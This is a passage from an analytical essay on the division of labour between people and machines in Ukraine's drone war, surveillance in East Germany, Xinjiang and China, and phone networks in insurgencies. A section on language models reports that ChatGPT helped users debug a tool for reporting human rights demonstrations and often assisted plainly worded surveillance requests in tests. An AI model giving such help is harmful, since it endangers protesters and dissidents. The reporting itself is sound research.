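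Few reports seem to lead to a strike. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, runs a similar chatbot. It says it received over 100,000 reports, checked them against drone and satellite images and passed the results to the artillery, which scored several hundred effective hits. That is a few hundred reports per hit, and the agency has good reason to advertise its success. Presumably many people reported the same convoy, or one that had already left.

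Residents who send reports may go to prison if Russian soldiers find the messages on their phones. Under the laws of war, civilians also lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the enemy may prosecute them for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts sending tactical intelligence to attacking forces as direct participation. It is less clear whether this covers someone who photographs a column without knowing what the army will do with the picture. The case for treating the sender as a participant is stronger when the army has asked for something specific. Fedorov said the government once asked eVorog users to look for a Russian jamming device, and that someone in the Zaporizhzhia region responded.

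Microphones do a similar job for drones in the air. Defense One's *Ukraine's cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024) credits two Ukrainian engineers with the idea for Sky Fortress, a network that then had almost 10,000 sensors. Kaszeta's *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (2026) gives a reported total of 14,000 to 15,000. Each microphone sits in a small dish on a radio tower or telephone pole. Software recognizes the sound of a drone's engine and locates the drone, and crews with anti-aircraft guns follow the warnings on tablets. This part of the system uses machines instead of human informants, so nobody has to decide to report a drone.

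NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper from the NATO command that coordinates aid to Ukraine, puts the cost of 9,500 sensors at under $5 million, roughly the price of one Patriot interceptor. It also mentions a raid in which the defenders stopped 80 of 84 drones, but a single raid is little evidence of the average interception rate. The paper is also a weak source. It was prepared with AI tools and relies on press reports, and it says that the network already has about 14,000 sensors but that full coverage would require expanding to 12,500.

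### One strike from start to finish

Intelligence officers process the reports and pass them to DELTA, the software that gives Ukrainian forces a shared digital map, according to the German Marshall Fund's *How the War Makes Ukraine Leap Forward in Digitalization*. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) describes what happens after a strike. The sequence below, for an attack on a vehicle in occupied territory, combines these two sources with accounts of the drones. Many strikes happen without a resident's report because a drone crew finds the target itself.

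| Stage | What people decide | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting | A resident decides to report the vehicle | Diia confirms the resident's identity |
| Checking | Intelligence officers judge whether the report is credible | Recognition software searches drone video for vehicles |
| Planning | A commander assigns the target to a crew | DELTA shows the vehicle on the map |
| Flight | The pilot finds the vehicle and chooses to attack it | Recognition software helps the pilot lock on |
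| Last stretch | Nothing, if jamming has cut the link | The drone steers itself to the target |
| Confirmation | The crew uploads its video and specialists judge it | DELTA credits the unit with points |
| Resupply | The unit's commander chooses what to buy | An online shop passes on the order |

The resident, the intelligence officers, the commander and the pilot can each prevent this strike by doing nothing, but they know very different things. The resident has seen the vehicle but doesn't know what will follow from reporting it. The pilot sees the target on video moments before the attack, and so knows much more about it than an officer in Gaza could learn from a name on a list. But another crew can attack the same vehicle later, so a pilot who doesn't attack may only delay the strike.

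### Points for confirmed hits

The specialists who check the videos work for Brave1, a government programme that connects soldiers with weapons makers. Units receive points, called ePoints, for each confirmed hit and spend them on drones and other equipment in an online shop. They can also earn points for reconnaissance, supply runs and evacuating the wounded, according to Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinští velitelé objednali za bojové body techniku za 21 miliard* (2026). National Guard units have collected 1.7 million points worth $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026), so a point is worth about $115. Goods in stock arrive in about eight days, according to Mukhina's *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine's unique 1,800-item weapons store?* (2026).

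The scheme lets the defence ministry influence hundreds of units without giving each one orders. In late 2025 the ministry raised the reward for killing or seriously wounding Russian soldiers. Fedorov, by then defence minister, credited the higher reward for the record 35,300 such casualties that Ukraine claimed for March 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). According to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026), the ministry also planned to vary points by distance to encourage units to hit supply lines and Russian drone crews further back.

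Points also make shirking harder. A rifleman can miss deliberately and hope that nobody notices, but a drone crew that avoids attacking has no videos to upload, so its unit earns fewer points, buys less equipment and drops in the ranking that Brave1 publishes every month. A crew that holds fire because it is unsure what it is looking at also earns nothing. About 95% of drone units had joined the points system by April 2026.

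Ukraine's ministry counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). By November 2026 it claimed more than 2 million for the year and reported that the monthly total had risen from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October. Video makes these figures more reliable than most wartime claims, but the government checks the videos and also publishes the totals. Averre points out that a hit doesn't necessarily destroy its target. Some of the growth may also come from better recording, because units have a strong incentive to film every hit.

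### Why drones steer themselves at the end

The most common small attack drones are FPV (first-person-view) models, which a pilot steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. Jammers can break the radio link by transmitting noise. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months until early 2025, came away "a bit disillusioned" by jamming (Axe, 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*). One solution is to control the drone through a long fibre-optic cable. Another is terminal guidance, in which the drone steers itself for the last part of its flight.

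Terminal guidance usually needs only an added module with a chip and sometimes a camera, according to *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The software helps the pilot recognise an object and lock on to it, and the drone can then reach it without further steering. The drone flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres this way, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. At 100 kilometres an hour, that would take between 4 and 36 seconds.

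Like jamming, a shortage of people encourages the use of AI-guided drones. Ukraine is short of soldiers, especially infantry, partly because some men avoid the draft or leave their units without permission. It can't spare trained pilots for repeated missions that fail because of jamming, and new pilots need only about 30 minutes of training to use the AI-guided drones. Russia has more soldiers, but it expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026). Both countries would benefit if one operator could manage several drones.

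How much control the pilot loses depends on the drone. With Ukraine's TFL-1, a person chooses the target, and the drone can finish the attack alone if the link fails (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026, *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*). Once the link has failed, the pilot could not call off the attack if an ambulance pulled up beside the target in the final seconds. Wood and colleagues discuss this "last mile targeting" separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an attack.

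The Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses against supply vehicles, leaves more of the choice to software. An analyst at the defence publisher Janes says Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto targets they find, according to Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*. A drone used this way is an autonomous weapon, because a person chooses the area and the drone chooses the vehicle. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, calls the Hornet's guidance semi-autonomous, which may mean that an operator often still approves the target. (The distinction matters in treaty talks on autonomous weapons.)

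Bondar concludes that Russia has probably gone further by using a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them, but enough computing power to recognise targets. The evidence comes from Russia's enemy, but a missing radio link is fairly hard to misread. Bondar adds that V2Us have caused civilian casualties and that Russia has continued to develop them.

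An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thinks drone operators will still be needed in the medium term, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone might develop a fault on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

### Hit rates and crews saved

The most widely quoted estimate of terminal guidance's effect comes from Bondar's 2025 report for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She put the success rate at 10–20% for manually controlled drones and 70–80% for those that navigate autonomously. At the midpoints of these ranges, a crew would need an average of nearly seven drones per hit without the software and between one and two with it. If every flight took the same amount of work, one crew with the software could make as many hits as five without it.

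The fivefold saving is probably an overestimate because it leaves out the time crews spend moving, hiding and making repairs, as well as the work of the people who write the software. The hit rates are estimates by one analyst, Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Nobody has published an independent measurement for 2026, after another year of Russian countermeasures.

Estimates of how common the technology is are even rougher. Bondar thought the Ukrainian military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from 0.5%. Breaking Defense (2025) expected this to increase killing power twelvefold, but that figure is hard to reproduce. If half of a fixed number of drones became three or four times as likely to hit, total hits would increase only by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

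There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share that Ukraine reached. Axe, a journalist who covers the war, writes that AI targeting spread widely among short-range FPV drones in 2025 and among medium-range drones in 2026. Ukraine makes millions of short-range FPV drones and tens of thousands of medium-range drones each year. RSIS reports that analysts assessed 130 medium-range strikes carried out on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. This is independent evidence that these drones work, but it covers a tiny fraction of the hits the ministry claims, which for all kinds of drones exceeded 151,000 in March alone.

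The evidence for one operator controlling many drones is weaker still. Since 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted a large drone that would manage up to ten small ones. Bondar found no public evidence that anyone has used it this way, and Ukrainian soldiers she spoke to had not seen it. However, she reports that V2Us seem to coordinate in groups by recognising visual markings on each other.

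A small team may be able to attack with many drones at once without coordinating them as a swarm. If each Hornet can find a target vehicle on its own, the team can launch one after another without a pilot for each. There are no good figures for how much this has reduced the number of people needed. The team would also lose the chance to look at each target before attacking, so fewer people would be able to object.

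### Starlink, DELTA and Chinese parts

Drone crews are spread over a front hundreds of miles long, but many use the same satellite internet service, Starlink, to send video and messages. It belongs to SpaceX, an American company that Elon Musk controls. On 24 July 2025, a software failure took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian front. Musk has said that in 2022 he refused a request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet, an operation too large for any one drone pilot to have stopped by refusing to fly.

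Russian forces had also used Starlink. When they lost access in 2026, they turned to mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay signals to one another, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy publication. So a supplier's decision can hurt either side, although the Russians found at least a partial substitute.

Horowitz and colleagues call both Starlink and China's manufacturers "mercurial". Ukraine has reduced its dependence on China. Nearly all its drones used Chinese components in the first year of the war, but by 2025 the share had fallen to around 38%. Ukraine's own drone factories are harder to disrupt because many are small, scattered workshops. Russia has attacked them repeatedly without meaningfully reducing drone production.

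Ukraine has more control over DELTA, which the military-technology group Aerorozvidka began developing in 2015. But because DELTA combines several functions, one successful cyberattack could disrupt the shared map, the checking of hits and the points that units use to buy drones. Its operators can also see what thousands of crews are doing, which makes it much easier to notice when a unit quietly withdraws.

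DELTA also supplies most of the roughly five million labelled battlefield images that Ukraine uses to train target-recognition software. The same team's detection system analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month, according to the ministry. Britain and Denmark have negotiated access to the training platform for their own systems. Crews who upload videos to earn new drones are therefore also helping to build software that may reduce the number of crews needed.

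### Dispersed people or a wartime state?

The strongest evidence from Ukraine that dispersed people with cheap tools can beat a stronger, more mechanised army is from 2026. Horowitz and colleagues, all former Pentagon officials, credit drones with a large part in Ukraine's recapture of 78 square miles in five days in February and its further gains that spring. They estimate that drones cause 75–85% of casualties in the front-line zone. According to Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, Fedorov has since claimed that drones make up 95% of battlefield strikes, but that figure counts strikes rather than casualties and comes from the politician who built much of the drone programme.

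Ukraine's drone crews belong to an army with conscripts, artillery and commanders. Military Times cites the retired Australian general Mick Ryan, who argues that drones have complemented infantry, tanks and artillery but not replaced them, because drones can't hold ground as soldiers can. It also cites Ukrainian officers who told RUSI that drones work best together with artillery.

Even the shop, though well known, supplies only a small share of Ukraine's drones. It had delivered about 774,000 pieces of equipment by November 2026. Ukraine made an estimated four million drones and other robotic systems in 2025 and was on track for five to six million in 2026. Even if every item the shop delivered was a drone, that would be roughly an eighth of production since the current scheme began in August 2025. Most drones must have reached the front in other ways, including central government supply.

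Foreign governments pay for much of this. In June 2026 the European Union was finalising a €90 billion loan to Ukraine, with €6 billion earmarked for drones. Ukraine lacked the money to make full use of between $25 billion and $40 billion of its production capacity. Rebels in Myanmar's civil war, who also use drones but have no such state supporting them, are a fairer test of what dispersed people can do.

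Russia also relies on people as well as machines, and it has copied many of Ukraine's methods. Civilian engineers and volunteers build new drones in garages, and the government pays to mass-produce those that work in battle, such as the Molniya. Private drone schools update their courses faster than the army can. Russia was also the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale. According to the ISW, an American research institute, Russian FPV drones have threatened a highway 25 to 54 kilometres behind the front so seriously that Ukraine temporarily closed parts of it to civilians.

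Russia also gets past Ukraine's defences with new jet-powered drones, which are much faster than the ones Sky Fortress was built to detect by sound. Ukraine shoots down 55% of them (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*), compared with the 80 out of 84 drones it stopped in that one raid. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy says Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

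The number of hits is also a poor guide to who is winning. Ukrainian drone crews made 819,737 confirmed hits in 2025, but Russia still occupied another 4,336 square kilometres of Ukraine that year because it could replace the soldiers it lost with new contract recruits. Horowitz and colleagues think Ukraine's better drones help it keep defending itself, but doubt this has made a settlement more likely.

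## Human work inside mass surveillance, from the Stasi to Xinjiang

Most Ukrainians who report Russian vehicles want their army to find the vehicles, but a government that spies on its own citizens has to recruit informants from the people it distrusts. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, carried out its surveillance mostly by hand. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 informants in a country of some 16 million, so roughly one person in 60 worked for it.

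Informants in church groups, offices and even marriages gave the Stasi detailed knowledge of individuals. Officers used their reports to ruin careers and friendships quietly, which attracted less attention than arrests. In June 1989 the Stasi counted about 2,500 people in opposition groups and considered 60 of them the hard core.

That list was of little use in Leipzig four months later, because most of the tens of thousands of marchers had never belonged to an opposition group. Before the marches, on 31 August, Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, asked his regional commanders whether an uprising like that of June 1953 was about to break out. One assured him that it wasn't, but another reported a foul mood in his district. The Stasi could find out that people were angry, but it could do little about the reasons and could not quietly intimidate a whole city.

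### From an electricity meter to a police visit

China has automated part of this work in Xinjiang, a north-western region where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. By 2019 the authorities were holding up to a million people in political education camps, according to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*. One of their main surveillance systems is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a database that combines records about everyone in the region and flags some people as suspicious.

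Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use with IJOP and had a Berlin security firm reverse-engineer it. The researchers learned a lot about what officials must enter and do, but much less about how the central database processes the information, because they had no password for the database.

Machines and officials both collect the data. Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones record where people go. Drivers must swipe an identity card to buy fuel, and the platform also draws on electricity records. During home visits, officials enter details such as a person's height, blood type, car and relatives abroad. They also check phones for 51 internet tools that the authorities consider suspicious, including WhatsApp.

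The software then applies what seem to be mostly simple rules. For example, it raises a flag if the person buying fuel is not the car's registered owner, if someone uses an unusually large amount of electricity, if their phone drops off the network, or if they leave their home area without police permission. A relative's new phone number can also raise a flag. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares IJOP with five other systems and also concludes that simple rules, not machine-learned predictions, determine who is detained.

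A flag appears as a task on a local officer's phone. When the flag is for high electricity use, the officer finds out the reason and picks it from a menu that includes new appliances, renovation and farming. The menu also has an option for people considered suspicious because they have no explanation. The officer then decides whether the police should investigate further.

Depending on how dangerous someone seems, the authorities may limit where they can travel, confine them to their home or send them to a camp. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm at a shopping mall shortly after the police had released him from detention. Officers told him to stay away from public places. When he objected that he had moved around freely the week before, they answered, "They update the list every day."

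### 24,412 people in one week

The China Cables, internal party documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in 2019, show what happened to the people IJOP flagged. ICIJ reported that the Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news".

Some of the documents are daily bulletins that pass IJOP's findings to local party secretaries. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) concerns 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) concerns at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account three or more times with the same identity card.

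*Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers 19 to 25 June 2017, when IJOP flagged 24,412 people in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. About ten million people live there, so this was roughly one resident in 400. The table gives the results of the officials' checks.

| Result | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| "Education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
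| Could not be detained yet | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The Irish Times' *China Cables* concludes that officials considered almost everyone the system flagged worth detaining or interning. This is right if the count includes people they had not yet managed to detain, which brings the share to 90%. The bulletin has no category for people cleared after a check. There could be at most 419 of them, the number of flagged people its totals leave out, which is fewer than one in fifty of those flagged.

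Officers therefore visited people and questioned them, but the answers rarely seem to have led to release. Public officials had a better chance. If nothing turned up against them, they could settle the matter with their employer by writing a guarantee.

### Ten million people, 1,000 of them wanted

In the example of a town of 100,000, one in 200 residents was an insurgent. False alarms are a bigger problem when the wanted people are rarer. If the police are looking for 1,000 people among 10 million, a system that flags 99% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 990 wanted people and 99,990 others. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be wanted.

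For half of the flags to be right, the rate of wrong flags would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. A second test that was as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently would achieve the same thing, leaving about 980 wanted people and 1,000 others. But a second program that examines the same phone records will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. An officer who visits can learn something new, such as that a man lent his car to his brother.

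If each of those visits took half a day, 1,000 officers would need about 50 days to get through the list, and by then the system would have produced more names.

A government that doesn't care about mistakes can skip the checks and detain everyone on the list. This saves investigators, but holding all those people can take far more labour than checking the list would have. With one guard for every ten prisoners on each of three daily shifts, holding 100,980 people would take about 30,000 guards, along with cooks, drivers and builders.

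The authorities in Xinjiang ran camps, and since 2014 they have also sent 200,000 officials from government offices, state companies and public institutions to visit and monitor residents, according to Human Rights Watch. That is one official for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region, compared with one full-time Stasi employee for every 180 East Germans. The comparison is rough, because many of the visiting officials had other jobs and they may not all have served at once. Even so, the number of officials makes it hard to describe IJOP as a system that replaced people.

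Most officials also probably did not think of the flags as errors. In the example, the police want 1,000 particular people, but the authorities in Xinjiang treated using WhatsApp or having relatives abroad as suspicious in itself, so a flag for either was correct by their own rules, however harmless the person was.

### Facial recognition and later protests

Xinjiang is too extreme a case to show whether surveillance technology prevents unrest elsewhere in China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this by combining 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of security agencies' purchases from facial-recognition companies. They identified these purchases among nearly three million government contracts.

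Security agencies bought more of this technology in the quarter after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events), purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 of a contract.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether AI reduces unrest, because unrest also leads to AI purchases, so simply comparing places with more and less AI would not isolate AI's effect. Some weather conditions make unrest more likely, particularly when there is already unrest elsewhere in China, and the police cannot influence the weather. In prefectures whose security agencies had already bought one standard deviation more AI, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had bought more AI and more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals,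 schools and other public bodies.

Unlike the weather, police purchases of AI are not random, and a prefecture whose police buy a lot of it may also use other methods that the data do not record. The result for AI without cameras has borderline statistical significance in the simplest version of the test. Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI contributes to China's stability, not that it is the main cause.

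They also found that police forces hired significantly fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is some of the most direct evidence that surveillance software reduces the number of police a government needs. But it covers only new hires, so it does not show whether the whole force shrank, or by how much.

The finding that cameras need software fits an argument in *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper. The paper distinguishes visible cameras, which make people restrain themselves, from algorithms that identify particular people so that the authorities can intervene. Intervention still requires someone who can go to a person's door. Self-restraint may also wear off, since Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that people in China follow everyday rules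 more when the state monitors them, but that this effect weakens as they get used to it.

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) explains why a government would want to identify individuals. A dictator who can't identify his most determined opponents can keep the wider public content with welfare and public services, so that few people join a protest. Once surveillance reveals those opponents, he can save money by arresting them and spending less on everyone else.

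Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system whose first phase built population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring. Counties completed it at different times, so he compared changes in spending and arrests between counties that had finished and those that had not. Where the system was complete, local governments spent more on public security, held more political prisoners, and spent less on welfare and agriculture. Counties that expected trouble may have installed it sooner, which would exaggerate the effect on arrests. Xu used several statistical methods to allow for this and got similar results.

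Moscow police have made the kind of targeted arrests Xu has in mind. The metro introduced Sfera, a facial-recognition system, as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people over their part in protests, according to Sania and colleagues. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any new protest had begun. A few officers can handle a list of known protesters because it is much shorter than a list of everyone who behaves oddly.

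### Informants and party cells

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's surveillance power rests mainly on the Communist Party's organisation, which reaches into villages, workplaces and universities and can recruit people there to watch others. He thinks studies of cameras and software miss this. From scattered local disclosures, he estimates that around 1% of the population serve as informants, which is close to the East German share. Other dictatorships that buy the same cameras would still lack a party with branches in nearly every neighbourhood.

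IJOP supports Pei on this point. The June 2017 bulletin told prefectures to use the police, visiting work teams, local organisations and groups of ten households jointly responsible for security to check names. Without these people, the flags would have remained entries in a database. In *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen also treat the merging of digital technology with grassroots organisations as a central feature of the system.

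But the older methods were already becoming less effective before the new technology arrived. Human Rights Watch notes that the party used to monitor people through their workplaces, household registration and secret personal files, all of which worked less well once millions of people moved to other cities or took private jobs. A village informant can't follow a neighbour who has left for a factory a thousand miles away, but officials can track him through a database linked to his identity card. Pei is probably right that technology would achieve much less without the organisation, but the organisation may also be less effective without the technology.

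### What language models change

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are more likely to take over reading than any other surveillance task. Stasi staff opened letters and listened to telephone calls themselves. Older software could search messages for particular words, but it often missed sarcasm or slang. A language model can sort messages by meaning when given only a few examples.

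Some evidence suggests that people working for governments want to use these models, but there is little evidence of how well they work. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026), the tool was meant to find human rights demonstrations and report them to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT write sales pitches for the tool, so they may have overstated what it could do. In Hussain's own tests in spring 2026, ChatGPT still often gave substantial help with plainly worded surveillance requests.

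Language models can also summarise files. Hussain cites investigations into an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. These reported that the targeting software Maven included a language model for searching and summarising intelligence reports, though it is unclear how much anyone relied on it.

Suppose the police collect a million private messages a day, of which 100 would interest them. At ten seconds per message, about 350 people working eight-hour days could read them all. A model could do the same job for very little money. If it found all 100 but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, four people could read the 10,100 flagged messages. But if the police spent an hour questioning the sender of each one, they would need more than 1,200 officers.

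The table compares how people and machines have divided the work, and what language models could add.

| Task | East Germany, 1989 | Xinjiang, around 2018 | Likely effect of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following people | Officers and informants | Mostly cameras, checkpoints and phones | Small |
| Reading messages | Staff | Officials who search phones | Software could read nearly everything |
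| Choosing suspects | Officers | Simple rules and officials | Software could weigh whole files |
| Visiting and questioning | Officers | Police and visiting officials | Fewer visits if files explain more flags |
| Guarding prisoners | Guards | Guards | None |

The effect on police visits is the hardest to predict. A model that can read a whole file might link a rise in a man's electricity use to the welding machine he bought for his business, so an officer would not need to visit him. It might also flag something as suspicious in almost any long file, which would lead to more visits. OpenAI could close the accounts it discovered, but a company can't cut off a government this way if the government runs an openly available model on its own computers.

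Models could also make it easier to supervise officials. In Xinjiang, supervisors already use the app to score officers' work, and it records an officer's location when he submits information. A language model could also read every report and pick out those that give the same vague explanation for every household. This would make it easier to catch an official who protects people by filling in forms carelessly.

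### Officials who slowed the work or leaked it

Some officials in Xinjiang were lax in their work, though it is hard to tell why. In June 2017 the Autonomous Regional Party Committee complained that local officials were neglecting difficult cases and handling others poorly. It ordered them to report what they had done about each flagged person, including those who had moved or died.

Officials may have been protecting people they knew, or they may have been exhausted. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard on IJOP's tasks that their eyes were red. Officials also had reason to be afraid, especially those from ethnic minorities, because the authorities running the campaign that used IJOP also detained officials they considered disloyal.

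The clearest known case of obstruction involves Wang Yongzhi, the party secretary of Yarkand county in southern Xinjiang. He built camps and detained large numbers of people, but then had more than 7,000 of them released. According to party documents that The New York Times published in 2019, he worried that mass detention would damage the local economy and his career. The party removed him, prosecuted him and had officials across the region read his confession. He freed far more people than a single officer could have, because he controlled the camps as well as the lists. But he was also easier to identify and replace than thousands of officers who each did slightly less than they were told to.

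Amsterdam officials were able to openly stop using SlimmeCheck, an algorithm they had developed to detect welfare fraud. Tests found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens, and the city abandoned it after a series of audits. Of the six systems Sania and colleagues compare, it is the only one that officials are known to have formally shut down, while IJOP is still expanding.

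Leaking takes fewer people than obstruction, since one person with access can copy what thousands have written. Werner Stiller, a Stasi officer, fled to West Germany in 1979 with microfilm of secret files that exposed a number of East German spies. The China Cables were also secret, so somebody with access must have released them, deliberately or by accident. Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur woman living in the Netherlands, later said she had received the documents and helped make them public. The documents revealed the party's own figures for a week of detentions, more than two years after the detentions took place.

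## Resistance over networks the state can cut in Myanmar and Iran

A protester with a phone can send thousands of people a video of a shooting within minutes. But the phone also leaves a record of where its owner went and whom they called, and it works only while companies that answer to the government keep it connected. Opponents of the governments in Myanmar and Iran have therefore had to organise on networks that those governments can watch or switch off.

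### What a government can control

When someone in Yangon sends a message, it goes by radio to a nearby mast, through the operator's network, and usually on to a server in another country. A government can interfere at several points.

| Point of control | What a government can do there |
|---|---|
| Mobile operators | Demand call and location records, or have the masts in one district turned off |
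| International gateways, the few links between a country and the rest of the internet | Block foreign sites, or cut the whole country off |
| App stores | Press Apple or Google to remove an app |
| SIM cards registered to an identity document | Find out who owns a number |
| Banks and payment apps | Trace donations and freeze accounts |

A government can't fully use all of these controls at once. If it cuts the gateways, its opponents can't send videos abroad, but it also can't see much of what they are planning, and the country's banks and exporters lose business. Iran has reduced these business losses by building a domestic network that can run some services while the outside connection is down.

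A government needs very few people to shut down the internet. It sends an order to a handful of operators and can threaten the licence of any that hesitates. An engineer could refuse, but one willing colleague may be enough to replace him. Shutdowns don't always keep protests from growing, though. Hosni Mubarak's government in Egypt cut off mobile phones for that purpose in January 2011, and he lost power two weeks later.

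### Do phones help rebels or governments?

Two well-known studies of phone coverage reached opposite conclusions. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided Africa into 10,674 squares, each about 55 km across, and compared mobile coverage in 2007 with deadly organised violence in 2008. An otherwise average square without coverage had about a 1% chance of such violence. Coverage raised this chance by half in their simplest model, and nearly quadrupled it in a model that allowed for differences between countries. They argue that phones help rebel leaders check on their fighters, synchronise attacks by groups far apart, and spread news of government killings.

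The true effect in Africa is probably smaller. The data on violence come largely from news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about a killing in a place with phones. Pierskalla and Hollenbach reply that the effect was weaker far from the capital, where this bias should have made it look stronger. But another of their methods, which predicts phone coverage from the quality of a country's regulation, gives an estimate that is hard to believe: coverage raises the chance of violence by 18 to 29 percentage points, though only 3.3% of the squares saw any violence in 2008.

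*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) uses a phone company's records of its masts to study violence in Iraq from 2004 to 2009. When a mast first brought coverage to an area, violence there fell by about 40% of its average level. Masts that only added capacity to an existing network had no such effect. Violence fell even though insurgents could use phones to coordinate attacks and set off bombs.

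Shapiro and Weidmann offer two explanations. Residents could now give tips from home, without anyone seeing them talk to a soldier, and the Americans could intercept the insurgents' calls and track their phones. Records of both are secret, so the study can't show which mattered more.

Insurgents have treated phone networks differently from one war to another. In Iraq they attacked water and electricity networks but spared the phone masts, and threatened companies that were slow to build them. In Afghanistan the Taliban ordered companies to turn their masts off at night so that villagers could not call in tips. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, attribute such differences to two competing effects of phones, which make it easier for rebels to work together but also for civilians to inform on them.

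Both studies could be right. In a hypothetical district without phones, rebels attempt 10 attacks a month and the army stops 2, so 8 go ahead. Phones let the rebels attempt 15. An army that can't act on tips might still stop only one in five, and 12 would go ahead. If tips and intercepted calls let the army stop 10, only 5 go ahead. The army has to stop at least 7 of the 15 to keep more attacks from going ahead than before. American forces in Iraq could probably do that, but Shapiro and Weidmann point out that many African governments lacked the means to use information about rebels.

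Both studies count violence by armed groups, though the African one also includes some by governments. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) studied how a government's own violence changes with internet access by comparing different parts of Syria during its civil war. Where the internet was available, more of the government's killing targeted particular people, especially in areas it did not fully control. Where the government restricted access, more of its killing was indiscriminate. She argues that a government that cuts the network hampers its opponents but no longer knows exactly whom to attack.

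This does not prove that a shutdown causes massacres. A government may cut off a town because it has already decided to shell it and does not want witnesses or an organised defence. *CPH Tech Policy Brief 8*, the University of Copenhagen's summary of Gohdes's later book, says only that shutdowns are expected "to occur in the context of mass repression". One nationwide outage in Syria, in late 2012, may have been an accident. Edward Snowden, who leaked secret files from the US National Security Agency, claimed the agency caused it while trying to hack a Syrian network. Gohdes told EFF, an American digital-rights group, that leaving out this outage did not change the results of her earlier study of national shutdowns.

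Leaving the internet on may be no less harsh than cutting it, since the people the Syrian government singled out often faced arrest and torture. The same connection might help rebels organise an attack, neighbours report it, and police find people who posted about it. Which effect matters most depends on how many people are willing to inform and how well the government can use what it learns.

### Myanmar's resistance and its drones

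Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi in February 2021 and crushed the street protests against the coup. Many protesters fled to the countryside and took up arms. NDTV's *The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar* describes recruits who had been students, programmers, farmers and delivery riders. They formed hundreds of local groups with no single overall command, many of them called People's Defence Forces. Some answer to the National Unity Government, a parallel administration set up by ousted politicians and their allies, and others fight alongside ethnic armies that are decades older.

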